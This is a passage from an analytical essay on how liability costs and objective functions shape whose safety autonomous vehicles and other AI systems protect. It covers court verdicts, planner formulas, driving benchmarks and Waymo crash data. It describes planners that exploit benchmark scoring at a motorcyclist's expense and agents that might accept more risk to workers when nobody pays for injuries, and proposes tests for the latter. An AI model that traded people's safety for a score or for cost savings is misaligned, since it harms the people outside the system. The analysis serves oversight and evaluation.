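| **Total saved per trip** | **$0.73** | **$0.15** |

Slowing down saves the fleet operator more than $0.30 on Street A and less than $0.30 on Street B. An operator that only minimizes its costs therefore slows down on Street A and drives at full speed on Street B, even though slowing down would prevent the same number of deaths on each. A manager who compared past claims street by street could reach the same decision without knowing who lives there.

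Now suppose the fleet can lose at most $1 million for a death, because that is all it owns. Slowing down saves it $0.33 a trip on Street A and $0.10 on Street B, so it still slows down only on Street A. But $0.25 of the $0.33 comes from avoiding scrapes to the expensive cars parked there, so the safety of the people on Street A now depends on those cars. If the owners moved them into garages, slowing down would save only $0.08 a trip, and the fleet would speed up.

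If the fleet instead had to pay $10 million for every death, regardless of who died, slowing down would save it $1.00 per trip in payments for deaths alone, so it would slow down on both streets.

### When injuring people costs more than damaging property

Scrapes matter so much to the fleet in the example because the example makes them 500 times as common as deaths. In an ordinary collision, injuries are the larger expense. The average American auto liability claim in 2022 was about $26,500 for bodily injury and $6,500 for property damage, according to the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. At those averages, a company saves more on property than on injuries only if a precaution prevents at least five property claims for each injury claim. A parking sensor might do that, but a feature that brakes for pedestrians rarely will.

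Punitive damages can also make a death much more expensive. Suppose a jury on Street B adds three times the compensation, so that a $2 million award becomes $8 million. If juries did this after every successful claim, slowing down would save the fleet $0.45 a trip, enough to make it worthwhile. If they did it after one claim in ten, slowing down would save only $0.18. The fleet would break even if half of all successful claims led to punitive damages, but such damages are rare in practice.

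*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how large damages can be. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for the two to split. Trial judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

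Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In an earlier motion, Tesla argued that Florida law either rules out punitive damages in this case or limits them to three times the compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the same limit. If the court bases the limit on the $42.6 million in compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

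Both victims were outsiders who had not bought the car or agreed to any terms of service, and they were not in traffic. The verdict is therefore strong evidence that harming outsiders isn't always cheap. Florida also doesn't let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so Tesla itself would have to pay that part of the award.

But one verdict is weak evidence of what a typical death costs. Earlier lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance features ended in settlements or dismissals, and the company has kept settling since the verdict. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) covers a case over a fatal 2023 crash that had led to a federal defect investigation. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes another, confidential settlement with the family of a driver whose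 Model S hit a parked fire truck. The threat of a second $200 million verdict probably raised what Tesla was willing to pay, but the terms are secret, so the size of the increase isn't public.

Self-driving systems may face higher damages than human drivers even without punitive awards. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 judges, most of them American, a short description of a taxi that hits a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building blinds it. Half the judges read that a person was driving, and the other half read that the taxi drove itself. In both versions, the same company owned both kinds of taxi, and their accident rates were similar.

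In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. Judges assigned 52 percent of the fault to the taxi when it drove itself and 43 percent when a person drove it. Under the rules of the states involved, she could recover damages only if the taxi was at least half to blame. Sixty-seven percent of the judges assigned it at least that much blame when it drove itself, compared with 51 percent when a person drove.

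In the second experiment, the company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set an amount for pain and suffering. For the same injury, they awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a human drove it. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so the difference in averages comes from the extremes. Fewer judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself, and more awarded at least $1 million, though the second difference could be due to chance. About a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them wrote that they had too little information.

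Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret the results as bias against self-driving cars and worry that it will delay a safer technology. But the bias gives the company an extra reason to be careful around pedestrians, though it may fade once self-driving taxis become familiar. A company can also avoid some of the bias by keeping a person in the driver's seat. In several studies that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, people blamed the human at least as much as the machine for crashes in which the two shared control. The jury in the Benavides case likewise put most of the blame on McGee, who had settled before the trial.

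### Whether angry juries make people safer

The best-known story about a company pricing lives concerns the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the benefit. Ford estimated that a fix costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns, at $67,000 each, and 2,100 burned vehicles, at $700 each. The benefit came to $49.5 million and the cost to $137 million. Many readers concluded that Ford had chosen not to prevent the fires because paying damages was cheaper.

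The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed most of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for the federal road-safety regulator, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The memo covered cars and light trucks across the whole American industry, and it dealt with leaks when a vehicle rolls over, not with rear-end collisions. The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, not from a forecast of what Ford would pay in court.

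Schwartz's account weakens the memo as evidence that liability set Ford's risk tolerance, but it doesn't clear the company. The jury in the lawsuit of Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old badly burned in a Pinto fire, saw a different document, which recommended that Ford save $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protection for fuel tanks. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

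General Motors had a similar memo. In 1973 one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 and divided the result by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which came to about $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had heard about the memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu fire. A judge reduced the sum to about $1.1 billion.

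In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether juries punish companies for selling dangerous cars or for calculating whether to make them safer. Several hundred adults eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. The mock jurors punished the company more heavily when it had done this analysis. They punished it more heavily still when it had put a higher value on each life, apparently because they used the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

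That gives companies an incentive not to calculate these costs. If a fleet manager calculates that slowing down on Street B would cost $2.5 million for each death prevented, after subtracting the savings on scrapes, a plaintiff's lawyer can use the calculation as powerful evidence against the company. A manager who picks the same speed by feel leaves no such evidence and puts pedestrians in the same danger, but nobody has checked whether the speed makes sense.

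Juries can still punish a company that never put a dollar value on a life in writing. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case argued that the Model S should have blocked Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside the lane. That argument didn't require a document like the Ivey memo. A company that wants to avoid such a verdict has to consider which safety features its cars lack, in addition to what its internal documents say.

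Business groups expect the opposite effect. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which a trade association for insurers also signed, describes the verdict as a penalty on a company for offering one safety feature without others. The groups predict that manufacturers will abandon new safety technology rather than risk the same treatment. They add that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car brake unnecessarily and cause a crash behind it. Designers do have to balance false alarms against missed obstacles, and Uber's engineers in Tempe erred badly toward missing obstacles. But the groups represent the companies that pay damages, and their prediction is hard to reconcile with Tesla's sales pitch, because a company that earns money from driver assistance has good reason to keep selling it and to add a camera.

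Juries' anger probably makes companies more careful about deaths likely to end up in court with a sympathetic victim and a rich defendant. It does much less for people whose families never sue, and it discourages companies from writing the analysis that would let a regulator or an insurer see whose safety they have traded away.

### The case for tying damages to earnings

Some economists would defend the fleet that slows down only on Street A. Dominioni sets out two versions of the argument, which Avraham and Yuracko drew from the economic literature in order to attack them. The first is that society loses less when accidents happen to low earners, because their injuries destroy less production. The second is that poor people spend less on reducing risks because they need the money for other things, so a company would waste resources if it spent more on their safety than they would.

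Avraham concedes that it is "extremely difficult" to show that targeting disadvantaged people is inefficient on standard economic assumptions. He and Yuracko make three main replies. First, they argue that tables separated by race and sex are less accurate than they look. Second, they argue that the tables carry past discrimination forward, since a group that employers underpay will have a low average wage regardless of what its members could have produced. Third, they argue that people care about fairness, so a system that steers accidents toward Black girls does harm that the calculation leaves out.

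The reply about discrimination is strong against the argument from production, which depends on wages reflecting what people contribute. It is weaker against the argument from willingness to pay, because people who are poor because of discrimination still have less to spend on safety.

Dominioni answers that second argument by suggesting that a court could ask how much money people would want before they accepted a risk, rather than how much they would pay to avoid it. In experiments, the amount people want is often larger than the amount they would pay, and their wealth doesn't limit it. Someone on Street B might be able to pay only $10 a year for slower robots, yet refuse $200 a year to put up with fast ones. The right question depends on whether the company has a right to endanger people or the people have a right to safety, and economics alone can't determine which of them has the right.

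Dominioni also argues that separate tables distort awards they were never meant to affect. People's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. A judge who has just read a low average wage may therefore award less for pain, even though pain does not depend on earnings. The Israeli judgments offer some evidence against this, since the gaps in predicted earnings did not carry over to other kinds of damages, but those judges were not using separate tables.

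The argument from willingness to pay also works better for customers than for outsiders. If a bus company takes less care because its passengers prefer cheap tickets, the passengers at least pay less. A pedestrian on Street B gets nothing in return for the extra risk, because the $0.30 that the fleet saves on each trip goes to its owners and to the people who order deliveries, many of whom may live on Street A.

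## Reading whose risk a system's objective counts

A death may cost a payer $6 million on one street and $2 million on another. One way that difference could affect a machine is through its objective, the quantity its software is designed to minimize or maximize. Self-driving cars are the best systems for learning to read an objective, because researchers and at least one company have published theirs in detail.

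### How a planner chooses a path

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car goes next. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published both the mathematics and the code of one. It works in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user nearby.
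2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exposes someone to more than a set maximum risk drops to a lower level, and the planner uses it only if nothing better exists.
3. It calculates a cost for each path at the highest available level.
4. It picks the cheapest path, follows it for one time step and starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where each road user will go, as a spread of likely positions around a best guess, and the planner gets the probability by comparing that spread with the car's own planned position.

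The harm estimate runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the worst possible injury. It starts with how abruptly the crash would change a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle of the collision. The harm to A is then

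*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, so that *H* follows the probability of a serious injury. The term *c*_area depends on where the impact lands. The coefficients for vehicle occupants are separate from those for pedestrians and cyclists.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car traveling at 10 meters per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 meters per second and the car's by about 0.5. The formula therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the pedestrian.

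Each road user's risk on a path *u* is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment along it:

*R*(*u*) = max(*p*(*u*) × *H*(*u*))

The formula has no variable for a person's age or gender, or for the value of anything the car might hit. Geisslinger and colleagues left out property damage because they hold that injuries to people must clearly take priority over it, and they left out personal traits partly to comply with ethics guidelines and the law in many countries. The philosopher Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, gives an example that supports leaving out property damage. A driver must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars. Kauppinen thinks the driver should set off the rock slide.

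A planner built to minimize liability would replace *H* with the chance that a claim succeeds times the amount the company then pays. To calculate that, the software would need inputs such as the street, a pedestrian's apparent age or the make of a parked car. An inspector who finds such an input in a harm estimate should ask what it is for. Finding none rules out only the most direct way to factor in liability, since a manager could still set a higher speed cap for one neighborhood elsewhere in the system.

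### How the planner divides risk between people

When a valid path exists, the planner adds up three costs:

*J*_total = *J*_Risk + *J*_Mobility + *J*_Comfort

Mobility covers how quickly the car reaches its destination, and comfort covers how smoothly it drives. The risk cost combines four principles, each with a weight *w*:

*J*_Risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

- *J*_B is the average risk across all road users. Minimizing it alone would be the utilitarian choice.
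- *J*_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalizes paths that load the danger onto one person.
- *J*_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The planner raises it to a power of at least 1, which shrinks it, because otherwise remote possibilities would dominate.
- *J*_R adds up the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a share of responsibility between 0 and 1. Subtracting it makes their risk count for less.

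(The published formula repeats *J*_B in the last term, but the text shows it should be *J*_R.) The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk from the second step.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on which terms the objective includes. A self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can pass close to the cyclist, pass farther from the cyclist but close to a concrete wall, or wait. Risks are in units of 1 in 100,000, and the time lost by waiting counts as 5 units. The example ignores worst-case harm and responsibility. The last three columns show each path's total penalty under three objectives.

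| Path | Occupants' risk | Cyclist's risk | Own risk only | Average risk | Average risk plus inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 6 | **1** | **3.5** | 8.5 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A car that counts only its occupants' risk passes close to the cyclist. A car that minimizes average risk does the same, because the close pass puts the two parties in slightly less danger overall. Adding the inequality term makes the car pass wide. A maximum acceptable risk of 3 rules out both ways of passing, so the car waits.

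The passengers lose the time in the example, so the planner is trading the cyclist's safety against its customers' time and comfort, although it never trades a person's safety against property. It chooses a path based on risk alone only when no valid path remains. The maximum acceptable risk and the weights therefore determine how much protection people outside the vehicle get. Geisslinger and colleagues did not settle those values, which they think society should choose.

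Small details of a formula can also reverse a principle. *J*_B divides the total risk by the number of road users, but *J*_R, as published, does not. With four road users, each person's risk counts for a quarter in *J*_B. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.3, the formula subtracts more for that person than *J*_B adds. Unless the other terms offset this, the formula would favor putting that person in more danger. The researchers intended the opposite, and dividing *J*_R by the same number would fix the problem. But an inspector who read only the names of the principles would miss the error.

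### What happened when simulated cars counted everyone's risk

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner gave its principles equal weight. The "selfish" planner minimized only the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner ignored risk.

The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard one did. The ethical planner's own car faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's, but other road users faced significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than anyone else, because a collision hurts them more.

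The harm formula helps explain why pedestrians and cyclists gained the most. A crash between two cars can hurt the occupants of both, so a car with a selfish objective also protects the other driver when it avoids the crash. Hitting a pedestrian barely changes the car's speed, so a selfish objective gives the car almost no reason to avoid the pedestrian.

The accident results were weaker. When the researchers added up the harm from collisions that happened in the simulation, the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for people outside the car. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the accident results deserve more attention than the paper gives them because they are the more independent test. The ethical planner chose its paths by minimizing estimated risk, so it was always likely to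 do well when graded on estimated risk.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticize the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the self-driving car's own point of view. If the car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, the planner may rate the maneuver as safe because its estimate includes the car's intended path. The other driver doesn't know that path and may have no time to react.

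Their planner therefore makes two estimates for each possible collision, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. It can minimize the first (an egoistic setting), the second (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). The researchers ran it through 683 scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest in merges and highway driving.

Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting cut the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, depending on how unpredictable the car seemed to others, and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

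Passengers lost little time under the collective setting, since the average distance the car covered in each type of scenario was within 2 percent of the egoistic figure and sometimes exceeded it. At a T-junction, the collective car might let another vehicle pass before turning, where the egoistic car would turn first. But the collective car also merged into gaps more confidently when other drivers could easily predict what it would do.

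Other road users in both simulations followed fixed paths and did not react to the self-driving car, while real drivers brake, swerve and sometimes take advantage of a cautious car. Because the simulated road users did not react, Geisslinger and colleagues had to leave responsibility out of their test. They also counted only one source of uncertainty, the prediction of other people's movements. Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, and they used a simple estimate of severity based on crash energy. Their scenarios also provide little evidence about crosswalks, where the difference between a selfish and an unselfish car should be largest.

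The results of both simulations are good evidence that changing an objective can move risk from outsiders to customers with modest drawbacks. But because nobody in either simulation paid damages, the results don't show which objective a company facing lawsuits would choose.

### Objectives built on fault

Some objectives ask who would be to blame for a crash as well as, or instead of, who would be hurt. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. It has five rules:

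1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Change lanes only when there is enough room.
3. Do not insist on having priority if others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can, unless doing so would cause another accident.

The model turns each rule into conditions that software can check. For the first, a car following another must keep at least this distance:

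*d* = *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*_r + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*

The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*_r and *v*_f. The formula is for the case where the front car suddenly brakes at rate *B*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, during which it may be accelerating at rate *a*, and then brakes at rate *b*. If the rear car keeps the distance and responds as required, it cannot hit the front car unless the front car brakes harder than *B* or rolls backward.

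*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for *ρ* and 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*. With these values, if both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), the required gap is about 34 meters. Lowering *B* from 8 to 6 shortens the gap to about 26 meters.

That change also shifts blame to the car in front. If that car then brakes at 8 and gets hit, it is responsible under the model because it braked harder than the rules allow, though a court might well disagree. The choice of *B* therefore sets both how much risk the rear car takes and who is responsible for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between safety and traffic flow, and argue that regulators should help set such values.

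Under the model, a vehicle that obeys the five rules is not responsible for an accident. Hasuo explains that this appeals to manufacturers because a clear boundary would protect them from unexpected liability. This is close to Casey's 2017 prediction of a safety rule that companies value partly because it limits what they might owe. But Mobileye's fifth rule also requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes when it safely can, even if it would not be to blame for the accident.

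Fault also affects how researchers score planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used benchmark that tests planners in simulations based on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. nuPlan penalizes only at-fault collisions, meaning those for which the tested car could be held responsible under its rules. A car loses no points if another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still. One at-fault collision with an object such as a traffic cone halves the score for the scenario, and one with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces it to 0.

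nuPlan thus ranks road users above objects, but it counts a dented car the same as a dead pedestrian. A planner also scores 0 if it makes too little progress toward its destination. Because the final result is an average over all scenarios, a planner that runs over one pedestrian ends up with the same score as an otherwise identical planner that gets stuck once.

*NAVSIM* (2024), a later benchmark built on the same data, likewise gives a score of 0 for a collision with any road user and 0.5 for one with a static object, and it ignores some collisions that are not the car's fault. Its developers admit that this scoring gives little weight to what happens behind the car. They suspect this is why a planner with only a wide front view scored 83.8 out of 100, close to the 84.0 of the best planners, which had extra cameras or laser sensors. A company guided by the benchmark would have little reason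 to pay for a rear camera.

A benchmark can become part of a planner, even though benchmarks are not the objectives of cars on the road. In a 2024 competition based on *NAVSIM*, which 143 teams entered, the winning system learned to predict the benchmark's scores for each candidate path and used those predictions to choose one. If the benchmark doesn't score a type of crash, a planner trained this way learns to ignore it.

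Developers can change the fault rules. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) still penalizes only at-fault collisions, but it always counts contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the car's fault. If a cyclist rides into a stationary car, nuPlan doesn't penalize the planner, while the newer benchmark gives it a score of 0. That score is unfair to the planner, but the rule removes any reward for finding ways to hurt pedestrians or cyclists without being at fault.

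### A box in the road

Suppose a self-driving car is traveling at 54 km/h with a motorcyclist following much too closely. An empty cardboard box blows into the lane, and the car has no room to steer around it. The car can either brake hard and stop before the box or drive over it. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Brake hard | Drive over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the motorcyclist hits the car | 40% | 1% |
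| Chance of a serious injury if that happens | 30% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of a serious injury** | **12%** | **0.1%** |
| At-fault collision under nuPlan's rules | None | One, with an object |
| Highest possible nuPlan score | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Braking loses points only for comfort, which makes up 2 of the 16 points in nuPlan's weighted average, while driving over the box halves the score. A planner that maximizes its score therefore brakes, although braking makes a serious injury 120 times as likely. A company that minimizes its expected liability may also prefer braking, because courts usually blame the driver behind.

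The Munich planner would drive over the box, as long as the box posed no danger to the car's occupants. It would discount the motorcyclist's risk because the motorcyclist shares responsibility for the danger by following too closely, but it never discounts a person's risk completely. Even at half weight, a 12 percent chance of serious injury far outweighs the damage to the box.

Mobileye's rules are harder to apply. They allow the car to brake hard, since the motorcyclist should have kept a safe distance. The fifth rule could still require the car to ease off the brakes if that would prevent the crash, depending on whether hitting a box counts as "another accident". But the formal version of the rule covers only maneuvers that would avoid the collision entirely. It does not require the car to ease off if that would only reduce the impact from 40 km/h to 15 km/h, even though the slower impact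 would be much better for the motorcyclist.

The main defense of fault-based objectives is that no car can prevent every collision that other people cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. If one of them swerves into it, the surrounded car has nowhere to go, and it could avoid such situations only by not driving. A car that allowed for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly would also have to keep such a large gap that traffic could not flow.

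They add that engineers can prove in advance that a car following their rules won't cause a crash, as long as its sensors work and the model's assumptions hold. By contrast, showing from experience that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer than human drivers, who are involved in roughly one fatal accident per million hours, would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again.

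Kauppinen offers a moral defense as well. He imagines three students who race each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The truck driver can hit them or steer onto the sidewalk and hit one man walking back from lunch. Kauppinen argues that the driver should not steer toward the man, because the students created the danger, whereas a car that only minimized the number of deaths would kill him.

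These arguments justify not penalizing a car for crashes it could not have prevented, and sometimes justify protecting a bystander ahead of the person who caused the danger, but they don't justify ignoring a motorcyclist whom the car can protect by damaging only a cardboard box. A better benchmark would penalize any injury that the car could have avoided without endangering someone else, whoever was at fault.

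Responsibility is also hard for a machine to judge. In a second version of Kauppinen's story, the three people are marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent onto a road open to traffic. To a car's sensors they might look exactly like the students, but they have done nothing careless. Geisslinger and colleagues make a similar point about a pedestrian who runs into the street to escape an attacker. A planner that heavily discounts the safety of rule-breakers will sometimes do the same to people who had no choice.

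### Objectives that outsiders cannot read

Planners that learn by trial and error use a reward chosen by their developers instead of a hand-written penalty for each path. In the reward that Distelzweig and colleagues published, a collision subtracts *α* + 0.1*v* from a simulated driver's score, where *v* is the driver's speed in meters per second and *α* is a number the developers set. The penalty is the same whether the driver hits a truck or a pedestrian. To test different driving styles, the researchers set *α* at 3 for cautious drivers and 0.2 for aggressive ones, along with other changes. At 10 meters per second, a cautious driver therefore loses 4 points for a collision and an aggressive one loses 1.2.

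A developer can also give a learning system a limit on risk instead of a fixed penalty for it. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a driving system to maximize reward while keeping the total risk to all road users below a threshold. They measure risk in much the same way as in Munich. When the system exceeds the threshold, training raises the penalty for risk. An inspector needs to know the threshold and whose risk counts toward it. Li and Okhrin also replay rare, high-risk moments more often during training, because ordinary driving contains too few of them to learn from.

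Companies mostly keep the cost functions and rewards of their commercial systems secret. Even when a company publishes a rule, as Mobileye has, outsiders can't learn from it which parameter values a particular car uses. A regulator or insurer with access could ask for the inputs to the harm estimate, the weight on passengers' time, the types of collision developers exclude from their tests, and any settings that vary by street.

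Public statements are a poor substitute for reading the objective itself. Christoph von Hugo's 2016 remark about saving the occupants of a Mercedes doesn't show what weight a Mercedes planner would give to a pedestrian, and neither does the company's correction. Von Hugo reportedly reasoned that saving the people inside a car is more certain than saving anyone outside it. A planner that multiplies probability by harm already accounts for that difference, so his reasoning would justify extra weight for occupants only if the company also valued them more.

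Carmakers have a commercial reason to favor passengers, since passengers have an incentive to choose a car that protects them whatever the consequences, as Geisslinger and colleagues note. Kauppinen argues instead that when someone has to bear the risk, it should by default fall on passengers before innocent outsiders, because people who choose to ride in a self-driving car help to create the danger.

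Language-model agents, such as one that schedules deliveries or runs a warehouse, are even harder to inspect, because no line of their code sets a value on a worker's safety. Testers would have to infer that value from the agent's choices. They could ask an agent to schedule forklifts in a busy warehouse and vary only who pays for injuries, whether the operator, an insurer or nobody. If the agent schedules faster driving when nobody pays, liability is affecting its risk tolerance. Testers could also have it choose between losing stock and accepting a small chance of an injury, and raise the value of the stock until its choice changes. If it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury to save $500 of stock, but not to save $400, it is valuing that injury at between $4 million and $5 million. It is unclear whether anyone has published tests like these, and the driving studies are no substitute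 for them.

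## Measuring who is protected in practice

Even if a company keeps its objective secret, outsiders can count the people its system injures. To find out whether the system protects some people better than others, they also need to know how often it could have injured each group and how dangerous the same places are without the system.

### How to make the comparison

The test has four steps:

1. Choose one harm and define it the same way everywhere. "An injury" works better than "a crash", which can mean a scratched bumper or a death.
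2. Divide the people exposed into the groups in question, such as passengers and pedestrians, or residents of rich and poor neighborhoods. To test whether property comes before people, compare two harms instead.
3. Divide the number of harms by exposure, such as miles driven in each neighborhood.
4. Divide that rate by the rate for human drivers in the same place.

If a system had *h* injury crashes in *m* miles, and human drivers had *H* in *M* miles on the same streets, its relative risk there is

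*R* = (*h* / *m*) / (*H* / *M*)

An *R* of 0.2 means 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If *R* is 0.2 in rich neighborhoods and 0.4 in poor ones, the system reduces injury crashes by a smaller percentage in the poor ones.

Figures from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, show why the fourth step matters. Waymo's safety page compares its injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026 with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

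| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are similar, but human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco, so Waymo's cars drive on much harder streets there. Los Angeles has the highest Waymo rate (0.86) and the smallest reduction compared with human drivers (65 percent), although it is one of the safer cities for human drivers. The rate matters to Los Angeles residents because it is the risk on their streets. The reduction is better evidence of how well the software performs there, though it doesn't explain why the software does worse than in the other cities.

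Streets within a city differ too, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are yearly averages. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Because the correction is a national average, it could distort a comparison of rich and poor neighborhoods. If people in poor neighborhoods report a smaller share of injury crashes, human drivers will look safer there than they are, and the robotaxi will look worse by comparison.

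Human drivers may also treat groups differently. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent Black and white men to a crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. About twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped as passed the white men. If this difference leads to more injuries among Black pedestrians, a robotaxi that cut everyone's risk by 80 percent would leave the ratio between the two groups' injury rates unchanged. Comparisons with human drivers should therefore also report each group's injury rate.

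### Why the insurance bill is a poor guide

The cost of insuring a system is not a reliable measure of whom it protects. In the United States, motorcyclists die nearly 27 times as often per mile as people in cars, yet insuring a motorcycle costs about half as much as insuring a car. The usual explanation is that a motorcycle is cheaper to repair and does less damage to whatever it hits, and that these savings exceed the cost of the extra deaths.

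Part of the difference may come from mileage, since people pay for insurance by the year and ride motorcycles less than they drive cars. If a motorcycle covers a fifth of a car's yearly distance, its insurance costs 2.5 times as much per mile, which is still far below the 27-fold difference in death rates. Liability insurance also covers only harm to others, so if a rider skids into a wall and dies, the insurer may pay only to repair the wall.

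A fleet's insurance bill can likewise fall while injuries rise. Suppose a delivery company pays $6 million a year for damaged property and $4 million for injuries. New software halves the property damage but increases injuries by a quarter. The bill falls from $10 million to $8 million, and a manager who watches only the total will think the robots have become safer. The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. At the awards assumed earlier, three compensated deaths on Street B cost as much as one on Street A.

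### Waymo's claims and crashes

Counting claims avoids some of these problems because each claim counts once, regardless of its size. Waymo (2024) reported a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million driverless miles. Compared with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared only with human drivers in newer cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

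A company that protected property first should show the opposite pattern, with a larger reduction in property damage. But the difference between 88 and 92 percent is too small to settle the question, because it rests on nine property claims and two injury claims (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). By a standard calculation, two injury claims are compatible with a true reduction anywhere between about 70 and 99 percent. Claims also miss injured people who never make one, and the study used them to represent at-fault collisions, so it has some of the same gaps as fault-based scoring.

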